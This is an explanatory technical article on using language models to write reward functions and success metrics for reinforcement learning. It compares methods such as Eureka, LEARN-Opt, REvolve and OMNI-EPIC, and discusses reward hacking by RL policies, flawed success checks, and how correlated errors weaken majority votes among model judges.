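# Letting language models define their own success criteria when searching for reward functions

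## Reward functions, fitness functions and who says what success is

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards behaviour that collects a higher total. The reward function is the code that produces the number. The policy is the rule the agent has learned for choosing an action in each situation. A rollout is a recorded run of the trained policy, stored as video or as the underlying numbers. For a simulated walking robot, those numbers might be joint positions, speeds and contact forces over a thousand time steps.

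Writing a good reward function is slow, even for specialists. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had arrived at their most recent reward function by trial and error. Language models can now do much of this work. The model writes a batch of candidate reward functions, and a search trains a policy on each and keeps the candidate whose policy does best on a measure called the fitness function. People supply the fitness function in most systems, but in some newer ones a language model drafts it too, from a text description of the task.

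### Why the goal makes a poor reward

A designer may need a reward function that differs from the fitness function, because rewarding an agent only for the desired outcome can work poorly. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) tested this in a small simulated world where the goal was for the agent to eat. When they rewarded the agent only for eating, it did badly.

In Singh and colleagues' experiment, an agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for each time step it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. They tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn under each function for a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Many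 of these rewards led to more eating than any reward built from the fitness measure alone. The best reward function gave −0.05 for hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 for thirsty but not hungry, and 0.5 for neither.

The best reward for producing an agent that eats therefore includes a small penalty for thirst, even though the designer doesn't care about thirst. Fitness peaked when the penalty for a hungry agent being thirsty was 0.04. Rewards that made drinking too attractive produced agents that were rarely thirsty but didn't eat often enough. In a companion experiment, food was hidden in boxes and appeared only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward there favoured opening boxes from the start, before doing so added to fitness, so the agents were ready when the food appeared.

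The gap between reward and goal exists because real learners have limits. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues describe a well-chosen reward as mitigating an agent's limited computing resources. In robotics, the usual difficulty is that rewards are sparse. A faithful measure of success is often 1 if the robot did the task and 0 otherwise, so a robot that never succeeds by accident learns nothing. Designers therefore write denser rewards that give credit for partial progress, and can unknowingly change which behaviour is optimal.

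Booth and colleagues asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a version of the same hunger-and-thirst world, and 53% submitted one that failed to encode the task. One participant assigned −1.0 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to being fed and thirsty, and 1.0 to being neither. An agent adds up its reward over time, so the optimal policy under these numbers is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, even though they rank the states in a sensible-looking order.

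### The reward design problem

Once reward and fitness are separate, the designer's task has a compact statement, given here in a slightly simplified form of the notation in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods:

R* = argmax over R ∈ 𝓡 of E[ F( A(R) ) ]

𝓡 is the set of candidate rewards. A is the whole training procedure: it takes a reward function R and returns a policy trained on it in the given environment. F is the fitness function, which turns that policy into a single score, and E averages over the element of chance. The aim is to find the reward R* whose trained policy scores highest on F. (In the original version by Singh and colleagues, F scored the agent's entire history, learning included, across a range of environments. Later work mostly scores the policy that comes out of training.)

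R enters the formula only through A, so reading a reward's code is a poor guide to its quality, and a reward that works with one learner may fail with another. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by the true performance of the agents they produced, then changed only the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. The rankings at 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (0.07). In general, then, you have to train an agent on a candidate to find out how good it is, which is why reward search takes so much compute.

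The fitness function F, however, is given. The formula does not test whether F measures the right thing, and R* is the best reward only as measured by F.

### One round of Eureka

The present method of searching for reward functions with a language model goes back to *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023). Their system gives GPT-4 a short task description, such as an instruction to make a simulated ant run forward as fast as possible, and the environment's source code with any existing reward removed. GPT-4 then writes 16 reward functions as Python programs. Each program adds up several components, perhaps a term for the distance between fingertips and object and a penalty for spinning the object too fast, and outputs each component as well as the total. Some programs crash, but in every environment Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.

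Eureka then trains a policy on each working program, computes F for every policy and keeps the reward with the highest score. It gives the model a text summary listing the values of F and of each reward component at intervals during training. The prompt also advises the model to rewrite the whole reward if success stays near zero, and to rescale, rewrite or drop any component that hardly changes. The model then writes 16 new programs as revisions of the best one. A run lasts five such rounds, and Ma and colleagues made five runs per environment, for a total of 400 candidate rewards per task.

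*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* documents one round on a task in which a robot arm presses a button. The model wrote eight rewards, all of which ran, and each trained a policy for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did. The system kept the best reward and told the model how that reward's components for reaching, pressing and centring had developed, and the model returned a revised version.

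When Ma and colleagues withheld the component statistics and returned only F, the average score on one group of nine tasks fell by 28.6%. A single score is enough to pick the best reward function, but it doesn't show why that function did best or what to change next.

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of tasks across 29 simulated environments, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, since their detailed results show Eureka matching or exceeding the human reward on 24 of the 29 tasks. The result is still strong, especially because the training settings had been tuned to suit the human rewards. But Ma and colleagues used F both to select the winning rewards and to grade them, so the result shows that a language model can search well for a high F without showing whether F was worth maximising.

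### Where F comes from

People wrote every fitness function F used in Eureka's main experiments. Ma and colleagues took these functions from the two benchmarks they used, and list them all. For balancing a pole on a cart, F is how long the pole stays up. For the running ant, it is the distance gained since the previous step. For opening a cabinet, it is 1 if the cabinet's position exceeds 0.39, a threshold somebody had to choose. For putting a block into a bucket, it is 1 if the two are less than 0.2 apart.

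A fitness function F of this kind is a human metric, and a search with access to one while it runs is supervised. Supervised search is still the usual approach. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists what twelve methods, some in their automated variants, use to rank candidates, and eight of them use the benchmark's own score.

People can also supply F without writing it down, by choosing between rollouts. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas et al., 2024) used such choices to guide a search for reward functions for simulated driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a robotic hand. In each generation, ten evaluators each compared 20 pairs of 30- to 40-second videos and picked the one they preferred from each pair. The Elo system, devised for rating chess players, turned these choices into ratings, which served as F. Every candidate starts at 1500 and gains more points for beating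 a higher-rated opponent than a lower-rated one.

Hazra and colleagues ran the same search with a hand-written metric in place of the evaluators, then had a fresh group of people compare the final policies. The search with human preferences scored higher on all three tasks, at 1575 to 1529 for driving, 1586 to 1514 for running and 1594 to 1524 for the hand. Taken at face value, these gaps mean winning 57 to 60% of direct comparisons. It also scored higher on the hand-written metric, even though only the other search had optimised for it. Some of this advantage may come from the evaluators' comments on what they liked and disliked, which GPT-4 also saw, rather than from their rankings. Hazra and colleagues could run only two random seeds. The method also needs people throughout the search, so seven generations at this rate would take 1,400 comparisons.

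The remaining two sources use models instead of people. With a self-written metric, a language model writes F as code from the task description, as in LEARN-Opt, which Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) introduced in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. With a model judge, a language or vision-language model scores or compares the rollouts directly, without a metric in code. A search that relies on either source and never uses a human metric is unsupervised.

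The case for doing without people rests on a criticism of Eureka, which relies on a person to supply the fitness function. Hazra and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg dilemma, because anyone able to design a good fitness function could arguably have designed a good reward just as easily. Cardenoso and Caarls similarly object that Eureka automates the refinement of rewards but cannot define good performance, so the human effort moves from designing the reward to designing the metric.

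How much this matters depends on the task. In the hunger-and-thirst world, the metric is just the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, yet most of the experts failed to write a valid reward. In the cabinet and bucket tasks, success is also far easier to recognise than to teach. For driving, however, the hand-written metric that Hazra and colleagues used for comparison combines a collision penalty, a target speed between 8.0 and 11.5 metres per second, the distance from the planned path and several cut-off values, so it looks very much like a reward function. Booth and colleagues also concede that specifying the true metric is itself hard in many settings. The dilemma is therefore real for tasks where good behaviour is easier to recognise than to define, which are also the tasks where a short text description leaves out the most.

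Descriptions can also be wrong. In Eureka's DoorOpenInward task, F counts a success when the distance between the door handles exceeds 0.5, presumably because the doors are then open, but the official description says to close an open door. In a supervised search, F at least provides a check on the wording, whereas a model drafting F from that description would probably reward the opposite of the benchmark's task.

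### Proxies and reward hacking

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended goal, and the two can diverge. Reward hacking is scoring highly on a proxy through behaviour its designer did not want, as with the agent that drinks forever. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected score on it can never lower the expected score on the true objective. Their discouraging main result is that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only when either the proxy or the true objective gives every behaviour the same score.

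*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more forgiving definition. A proxy must correlate with the true objective under some ordinary baseline behaviour, and hacking means that optimising the proxy yields a worse true result than the baseline did. In the paper's traffic example, average speed is a reasonable proxy because higher average speed goes with shorter commutes in normal driving. A policy hacks that proxy if it raises average speed but makes commutes longer than they would be with typical human drivers.

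A reward search can go wrong at two levels, because the reward function R is a proxy for the fitness function F, and F is a proxy for what the designer wants. Failures of R are common. In *Causal Reward World Models* (2026), a study of 20 dexterous manipulation tasks, 10.4% of the rewards that Eureka generated let the agent collect a high reward while failing the task, and another 21.2% gave no useful learning signal. When F is a sound human metric, policies trained on either kind of reward score badly on F, and the search drops those rewards.

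Nothing in the loop does the same for F. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their task metric may not fully match human intent, and they give a small demonstration. For the simulated humanoid, F is forward progress per step. They let a person steer the rewards with written comments instead of the usual statistics, then showed 20 people videos of the result beside the best policy from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the version with human comments, which had a safer, steadier gait but ran a little slower, so a search ranking the two by F would have kept the other one.

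## How a language model turns a task description into metrics

A search over reward functions has to rank the policies it trains, even when nobody supplies a fitness function. LEARN-Opt works out the ranking from two pieces of text. The task objective is a single sentence, such as "Open the cabinet door". The system description is about a page long and covers the robot, its actions, the quantities it observes, and how an episode starts and ends. Cardenoso and Caarls give the language model no human metric and none of the environment's source code.

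The model uses these texts to write an analyzer made up of two short Python functions. The evaluation function reduces a rollout to a number, and the ranking function sorts the candidate rewards from best to worst by these numbers. Cardenoso and Caarls ran most of their experiments on gpt-4.1-nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, so the procedure doesn't need an unusually capable model.

### From column names to a ranking

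A simulator reports a robot's state as a list of unlabeled numbers, so LEARN-Opt first has to find out what each number means. It gives the system description to a mapping agent, a language model prompted only for this task, which returns the meaning of each position in the state and action lists. For example, the quadcopter's state has twelve entries, and the last three are its distances from the target along each axis. LEARN-Opt then trains a policy on each of the first candidate rewards, runs the policies, and saves the states and actions, which are the only data the metrics can use, in tables with these labels as column names.

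A wrong label would therefore cause errors in every later step. In cartpole, the pole-balancing task, LEARN-Opt's description lists the pole's position and velocity before the cart's, while the well-known version in the Gymnasium library lists the cart first. If the mapping agent followed Gymnasium's order instead of the description's, later steps would use the cart's position as the pole's angle.

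The next agent, the planner, reads the system description and the objective. Cardenoso and Caarls prompt it to reason step by step about how a good policy would behave. With that reasoning in its context, it proposes one or more numerical metrics and explains how each works and how to judge the result. For a quadcopter that should hover near a fixed point, it might propose the average distance from the target, where lower is better.

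The planner has no access to rollouts, so it has to predict from the task description which measurements will separate good policies from bad ones, including the odd policies that flawed reward functions produce. Cardenoso and Caarls settled on one measurement per analyzer because the system's choice of best candidate agreed less often with a human metric when they asked for more.

A coder agent receives the planner's proposal and the list of column names, and writes an evaluation function. The system tests this function on a sample of the recorded data before computing the metric for every candidate. The coder then receives the objective, the proposed measurement and the evaluation function's source code, and writes a ranking function, which the system tests in the same way. The search needs the ranking function because a number alone doesn't show whether higher or lower is better. For example,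 a hovering quadcopter should have a small distance, while a running ant should have a high speed.

LEARN-Opt goes through planning and coding three times, and the three resulting analyzers vote on the best candidate. It writes the analyzers in the first round and reuses them for the rest of the search. This reduces the number of calls to the model, but LEARN-Opt can't adjust the metrics if later policies do something unexpected. A person who watched those policies could still revise a human-written metric.

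### Code that runs but measures the wrong thing

The tests catch code that fails, such as a function that crashes or refers to a missing column. They don't include any rollouts that a person has marked as good or bad, so they can't catch a function that runs without errors but measures the wrong thing. In the cartpole task, a metric based on the cart's position instead of the pole's angle would pass. A ranking function that sorts in the wrong direction would also pass, and the search would then keep its worst candidate in every round.

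Other errors are harder to spot. The ant's objective is to run forward as fast as possible, and the description has a column for forward speed. However, that speed is measured in the robot's own coordinates, so "forward" means the direction the ant is facing. A metric that averages this column would give an ant running in circles the same score as one running straight ahead at the same speed. A careful coder could correct for this using the angle between the ant's heading and the target direction, which the description also lists, but no test would fail without the correction.

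Sometimes the table lacks a column that a metric needs. In the cabinet task, the robot should grasp a drawer. The table has the joint positions, the gap between gripper and drawer, and the drawer's position and speed, but no contact forces. The gap is therefore the only evidence of whether the robot is holding the drawer or dragging it open some other way. Metrics written by people don't have this limit. Eureka's fitness function for the ant, for example, uses an internal simulator variable that isn't among the observations. Cardenoso and Caarls treat this as a drawback, since the user has to know the simulator's code to write such a metric, but it also lets a person measure things that the agent can't sense.

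People write faulty checks too. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 61 defects in the hand-written success checks of 49 simulated robot tasks. They trace such defects to the quantity a check measures, the conditions it tests, or the moment it determines the outcome, any of which can be wrong even when the code runs without errors.

LEARN-Opt's small steps make errors of this kind easier for a person to find. Cardenoso and Caarls split up the work to keep each prompt simple and reduce hallucination, but the split also leaves a readable record of the column labels, the planner's reasoning, and the measurement in words. Someone who knows the task could notice in a minute, without reading any code, that the proposed metric for the ant ignores its heading. LEARN-Opt doesn't include this review, because it is meant to run without people.

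### How much the description gives away

People wrote the system descriptions and put a good deal of knowledge about what counts as success into them. Nvidia's IsaacLab, the simulator, has no official documentation for these environments, so Cardenoso and Caarls adapted documentation for similar Gymnasium environments and added information from IsaacLab's source code. The descriptions therefore give the model some of what a person learned by reading the code, although the model never receives the code.

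Cardenoso and Caarls also wrote a human metric for each task, which they withheld from LEARN-Opt and used to grade its final results. The table shows these metrics next to the relevant parts of the descriptions.

| Task | Relevant part of the description | Human metric |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Upright means that the pole angle is zero | Average squared difference between the pole angle and zero |
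| Quadcopter | Three columns hold the distance to the desired position | Average distance to the target |
| Ant | Forward is the positive x direction, and one column is forward speed | Average speed in the x direction |
| Humanoid | Same as for the ant | Average speed in the x direction |
| Cabinet | The drawer counts as open beyond 0.35 | Share of time steps at 0.35 or more |

In each case, the description names the quantity that the human metric uses. For cartpole, the model only has to decide how to average the deviation from zero. The cabinet text gives the 0.35 threshold four times, once under the heading "Success". Cardenoso and Caarls also took the threshold in their human metric from the original task description. If a self-written metric agrees with the human one on this task, it is partly because both use the same definition of an open drawer.

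This is a sensible way to use a language model, because whoever wants the drawer open has to decide at some point what counts as open, and a sentence is easier to write and check than a program. But on these five tasks, the model mostly translates a definition of success that a person has already written, so the experiments give little indication of how it would do with an objective such as "walk naturally", for which there is no obvious column or threshold.

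Errors in the description reach the metrics in the same way. The humanoid description lists 75 observed quantities but gives the length of the list as 36, which is the correct number for the ant. Counting the quantities would catch this error. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that the model's work depends heavily on the quality of the information it receives.

### Three ways to measure an open door

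Even a description with an exact threshold leaves room for different metrics. The following example is constructed, and its numbers don't come from any experiment. The objective is to open the cabinet door, each episode lasts 500 steps, and one column of the table, x, records how far open the door is. A planner could reasonably propose any of these:

- the furthest opening, which is the largest value of x;
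- the final opening, which is the last value of x;
- the share of time open, which is the fraction of steps with x above 0.35.

Suppose the search has trained two policies. Policy A pulls the door open quickly. The door is beyond 0.35 from step 50 to step 300 and reaches 0.38, but then the arm knocks it back to 0.10, where it stays. Policy B pulls the door slowly. The door passes 0.35 at step 400 and stops at 0.36, where it stays until the end.

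| Metric | Policy A | Policy B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furthest opening | 0.38 | 0.36 | A |
| Final opening | 0.10 | 0.36 | B |
| Share of time open | 50% | 20% | A |

All three functions would run on the sampled data and return a sensible number, and higher is better for each, so the tests can't be used to choose between them. If three analyzers each came up with a different one of these metrics, policy A would win the vote two to one.

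Most people who ask a robot to open a cabinet want to find it open afterwards, so they would pick B. But the human metric that Cardenoso and Caarls use is essentially the share of time the door is open, and A scores higher on that. Their metric is reasonable if the aim is to open the door soon and keep it open for most of the episode. The description could also mean that the robot succeeds if the door passes 0.35 at any point before the time limit. Both policies achieve this, so a metric that followed this definition exactly would score them equally.

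The metrics can also mislead because, according to the description, the environment resets when the door passes 0.39. A third policy might pull the door wide open within 50 steps. If the recording continues after the reset, the door is shut again in the next row of the table, and the robot starts over. The final opening then depends on where the last attempt happened to stop, and the share of time open includes only the few steps in each attempt when the door is between 0.35 and 0.39. On the second measure, the policy that opens the door furthest could easily score lower than one that stops at 0.36 and waits. To avoid this, the planner would have to connect a remark at the end of the description with the way the system records its data.

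### A success check written alongside the reward

Some systems have no human metric because the tasks are new. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) had language models invent one task after another for a simulated robot, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. Given a single prompt, a model writes the entire environment as Python code, including the reward function and a get_success function that returns true if the robot has completed the task. If the code doesn't compile, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times.

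The success function has a simpler job than LEARN-Opt's analyzers because it only has to give a yes or no for one policy, whereas an analyzer has to rank a whole batch. Faldor and colleagues also argue that the success function is less prone to reward hacking than the reward function, because the agent doesn't learn from it. For the task "run forward", the reward function might reward speed and rhythmic leg movements, while the success function only tests whether the robot has passed a certain point.

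The argument has some force, because an agent that trains on a function for two million steps, as these agents do, has many chances to stumble on flaws in it and be rewarded for exploiting them. A function used only to evaluate the finished policy doesn't give the agent these chances.

This separation is incomplete. When a policy fails the check, the system sends the task back to the model, which may change the reward function or simplify the world before the agent trains again. The check therefore influences which reward the agent ends up learning from. Some systems have no separation. In *SEES* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol writes a success function that also serves as the training reward, so the agent learns directly from the check. Those functions appear to be good, agreeing with the benchmark's official checks on 95.9% of episodes, but the argument from separation doesn't apply to them.

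Separation also doesn't help if the model misunderstands the task or makes the same mistake twice. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that checks written by models can, in general, share mistaken assumptions with the code they are supposed to check. For example, in one of the environments that Faldor and colleagues published, a robot has to push a large cube into a target zone with a radius of three metres. The success function should measure the distance from the cube to the zone, but it calls a helper function that always measures from the robot, then stores the result as "cube_distance_to_target_zone". A robot therefore passes the check if it drives into the zone without the cube.

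The reward function for this task calls the same helper, so the agent also earns its reward for pushing the cube by approaching the zone without it. The reward and the check agree, but both measure the wrong distance. For an almost identical task shortly before, the model had written a helper that compares any two objects, and measured the right distance. That check was still too lenient, because the task requires the entire cube to be inside the zone and the function only tests whether the cube's centre is. A cube two metres wide can therefore stick out by a metre.

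In another task, the robot has to push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump on top of the wall. The success function returns true whenever the robot touches the wall, so bumping into the bottom of it is enough. In a third environment, for which Faldor and colleagues didn't train an agent, the robot has to sort debris into bins on a building site. The reward function marks a piece of debris as placed as soon as it touches the right bin. The success function reads those marks, so its main evidence comes from the reward function, even though the agent may not train on the success function itself.

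Fifty people who watched videos of trained robots agreed with the success functions 72.7% of the time. That is low for a measure that decides whether a task has been learned, but the alternatives in 2024 were limited. Faldor and colleagues first tried vision-language models as judges and found them too inaccurate, though they expected such models to improve and become useful for tasks that are hard to check in code, such as arranging boxes to look like an elephant. Generated functions suit a system that invents its own tasks because they take little compute, return the same result every time on the same data, and can be written as soon as a new task is proposed.

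### Asking for requirements

In *Reward Copilot for RL-driven Systems Optimization*, Tandon, Mishra and colleagues work on computer systems, where an agent might tune a database's settings and has to balance speed, delay and memory use. Like Hazra and colleagues, they doubt that a fitness function is any easier to design than a reward, but they expect clients to be able to state their requirements.

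Reward Copilot takes two kinds of requirements from the user. Feasibility specifications are limits that a policy should respect, and optimality specifications are the metrics to improve, which the user ranks by importance. The search loop resembles Eureka's, with ten candidate rewards per round. The system scores each evaluation of a trained policy 1 if it violates no limits and 0 otherwise, and drops policies whose average score is 0.70 or lower. It ranks the remaining candidates by comparing them in pairs, using the user's order of metrics and a percentage margin. The winner then guides the next round, as the candidate with the highest fitness does in Eureka.

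Tandon and colleagues call this a surrogate for the fitness function. People don't have to combine everything into one formula, but they still choose the metrics, limits and priorities. The result is closer to a human-written metric with several parts than to one the model writes itself. It needs more input from the user than LEARN-Opt does, but leaves less to the model's interpretation. In the cabinet example, policy B would have won if the user had ranked the final opening first.

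Keeping limits apart from goals is also useful. In a weighted sum, a large gain in speed can make up for a broken memory limit, whereas a filter can remove a policy that breaks the limit before anyone compares speeds. The threshold of 0.70 weakens this benefit, since a policy that breaks a limit in a quarter of its evaluations still passes. That may be acceptable for a target such as average delay, but a limit that protects a machine from crashing would need a much stricter threshold.

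Tandon and colleagues tested Reward Copilot on cartpole and on Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. For cartpole, they used episode length and the movements of the cart and pole as metrics. Over 100 evaluation runs, Reward Copilot's rewards did about as well as Eureka's on a common fitness function and satisfied the specifications more often. The second result is less surprising because Reward Copilot selected its candidates by those specifications, which Eureka was not given.

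The Redis test also doesn't quite match the problem that motivated the method. The agent tuned four settings to make the database process a workload faster, and the main metric was the average number of operations completed in a given time. An engineer could have written that fitness function in one line. It remains to be tested whether a ranked list of requirements can replace a fitness function when the requirements really conflict.

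## How the metrics rank reward candidates and steer the next round

Cardenoso and Caarls call LEARN-Opt's three analyzers a council. In each round, the search trains policies on eight candidate rewards and gives every analyzer the same recorded rollouts. Each analyzer computes its metric for all eight policies, sorts them with its ranking function and votes for the top candidate, and the search chooses a candidate by majority vote.

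The vote ignores margins. In the constructed cabinet example, policy A beat policy B by only 0.02 on the furthest opening, while B beat A by 0.26 on the final opening, yet each result counted as one vote. Averaging the metrics would preserve the margins, but someone would have to choose a common scale for distances and percentages, which voting makes unnecessary. But a vote can fail to produce a winner, since three analyzers may pick three different candidates out of eight.

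The winner's code and metric values go to the generator, the language model that writes the rewards, which produces eight variations. The search repeats this step five times in a single conversation, so the generator's context also includes the earlier winners and their results. The metrics therefore affect both which reward the next batch starts from and what the generator tries to improve. For example, if the analyzers measure the ant's speed in whatever direction it is facing, the council may keep a reward that produced a fast, circling ant. The generator would then receive the code with a high speed and no evidence that the part causing the circling needs to change.

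A search can continue from several candidates instead of a single winner. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) compares ways of choosing the parents of the next batch. Eureka takes the best candidate of the previous batch. REvolve keeps a population of rewards, picks parents by fitness, and mutates or combines them. RF-Agent arranges its candidates in a tree and chooses which to develop next by balancing a branch's score against how rarely the search has tried it. With a population or a tree, a good reward that loses one ranking can still become a parent later. In LEARN-Opt, one wrong pick means that all eight candidates in the next round come from the wrong parent. Keeping several parents would therefore suit a self-written metric, whose rankings are less certain than those of a sound human metric.

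### Choosing the number of metrics and analyzers

To decide how many analyzers the council should have and how many metrics each should use, Cardenoso and Caarls randomly selected 150 sets of results, each with the recorded data for one batch of candidate rewards. They had the council pick the best candidate in each set and counted how often their own human metric picked the same one. They did this for the ant, humanoid and cabinet tasks and averaged the results.

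With three analyzers, agreement fell as the number of metrics per analyzer rose. With one metric per analyzer, agreement rose with the number of analyzers but did not differ significantly beyond three. The final system therefore has three analyzers with one metric each.

Extra metrics likely hurt because a planner that proposes only one picks the most direct measurement, such as forward speed for the ant. If it has to propose four, it may add steadiness or energy use, which the ranking function then has to weigh against speed. The human metric for the ant is speed alone, so an analyzer that also considers steadiness will sometimes rank candidates differently without being wrong about what a person would want. For an objective like "walk naturally", one metric per analyzer could well be too few.

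Cardenoso and Caarls tuned two of the search's settings by comparing the council with human metrics on three of the five tasks they also used to evaluate the system. The search never sees a human metric while it runs, and two settings can't carry much information about a task, so it is still unsupervised in any useful sense. The bigger problem is that someone with a new task can't repeat the test without first writing a human metric, and the evidence for three analyzers and one metric comes from tasks whose descriptions practically name the right measurement.

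### What three votes are worth

Cardenoso and Caarls use a council because a language model's output varies, and a single analyzer might settle on a poor metric. How much a vote helps depends on whether the analyzers make different mistakes. Take a choice between two candidates, and suppose each analyzer independently picks the better one with probability p = 0.7. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

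p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Voting among three independent analyzers raises the success rate from 70% to 78.4%. If the analyzers instead share one verdict in half the cases, perhaps because they all use the same metric, and that verdict is right 70% of the time, voting adds nothing in those cases. The overall success rate is then 0.5 × 0.784 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.742, or 74.2%, so half the gain from voting is lost.

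Voting can also lower accuracy. If a task description is easy to misread and each analyzer is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three independent analyzers is right 35.2% of the time.

A real council chooses among eight candidates, which helps if the analyzers' mistakes fall on different candidates. Suppose each analyzer is again right 70% of the time, wrong picks are spread evenly over the other seven candidates, and the system settles three-way splits at random. The council is then right 83.8% of the time, because two mistaken analyzers seldom agree. But if one candidate reward made the ant run in fast circles, every analyzer that ignores the ant's heading would pick it, and the extra benefit would disappear.

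LEARN-Opt's analyzers can easily share mistakes because the same small model, gpt-4.1-nano, writes all three from the same description. They also use the same column labels, so one wrong label can cause errors in all three. The three are probably similar, since the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, is set to 0.2 for the analyzers and 1 for the generator. The lack of a clear gain beyond three analyzers is also consistent with shared mistakes. In the two-way example, five independent analyzers would be right 83.7% of the time. With half the verdicts shared, five would be right only 76.8% of the time, compared with 74.2% for three, and an improvement that small would be hard to detect with 150 sets.

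Repeated answers from one model often share errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs in which 53 members of a graduate computer science course put each question to a model 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, 76% of gpt-4.1-nano's answers matched its most common answer on average, but that answer was correct only 40% of the time. In half the cases, at least 80% of its answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in half of those cases. The runs used a temperature of 1, so a low temperature doesn't explain the agreement.

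Using a different model for each analyzer may help less than hoped, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they were from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

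Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of independent votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the equivalent number above about 2.6. In the example where three analyzers share half their verdicts, φ is 0.5, so the council is equivalent to 1.5 independent judges.

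The correlation was even higher, at 0.44, when the models chose the better of two responses. Rewording the prompt or changing the temperature made almost no difference, and asking for step-by-step reasoning slightly increased the correlation. Even when all nine judges agreed about a pair of sentences, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

All these measurements come from questions with a fixed set of answers, and writing a metric in code leaves more room for variety. Picking the best single judge requires known answers, which an unsupervised search doesn't have. A vote may therefore still be the sensible default because it protects against one bad analyzer, though a unanimous council is weaker evidence than it looks.

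### Comparing rollouts in pairs

A language model can also judge the rollouts directly instead of writing a metric for them. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), a different team from Eureka's, used a model judge to help train drivers to "win races while obeying standard motorsport rules and maintaining good sportsmanship", a goal that would be hard to turn into a formula.

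In each round, a language model writes ten rewards, and the search trains policies on five of them. The judge then compares all ten pairs of policies. It receives up to three minutes of each race, cut into 15-second clips, along with the game's data on the cars. It describes and compares the driving in each pair of clips, then uses these descriptions to choose the better driver in a final prompt that doesn't allow ties.

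A Bradley-Terry model turns the choices into a ranking. It assigns each policy i a score bᵢ, and the probability that i beats j depends on the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(bᵢ − bⱼ))

Two policies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen over the other, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. The procedure searches for the scores that make the observed choices most likely, and the policy with the highest score wins. The Elo ratings in REvolve use much the same idea but change after each comparison.

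When the judge compares every pair exactly once, the Bradley-Terry model ranks policies in the same order as counting wins. The model is more useful when some policies have faced more or stronger opponents than others. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and all three beat the other two policies, each of the three has three wins and the same score, so the model can't rank them against each other. It also doesn't correct a consistent bias, such as a preference for fast driving over clean driving, because the bias affects all ten comparisons.

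Pairwise judging needs no absolute scale, but the number of comparisons grows quickly, from ten for five policies to 45 for ten. Training still uses more resources than judging, so Ma, Subramanian and colleagues also use the judge's stored choices to filter new reward functions before training. For each stored pair, they check whether the new reward function gives a higher average reward to the rollout that the judge preferred. A reward function that agrees with eight choices out of ten scores (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then train with the five highest-scoring reward functions.

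The filter needed about 100 stored preferences to predict the judge's later choices comfortably better than chance, but a four-round search has only 30 by the time it filters the last batch.

For the next round, the generator receives the winner's code, the values of its reward components during training, and written feedback from a person who has watched its policy drive. The new policies also learn partly from the winner's recorded experience, which speeds up training. The search therefore selects winners without a human metric, but a person still helps to steer it. A variant replaces that person with a language model but performs somewhat worse.

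### Scoring one subtask at a time

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) scores each policy separately. GPT-5 first divides the instruction into subtasks, about five for a simple task and ten for a long one. After training, the model looks at images from several rollouts of each policy and gives every subtask 1 for success, 0.5 for partial success or 0 for failure. The system selects the reward whose policy has the highest average score. It then gives the generator the explanations for the scores, which describe why a policy scored low, for example because the robot leaned on a box with its chest.

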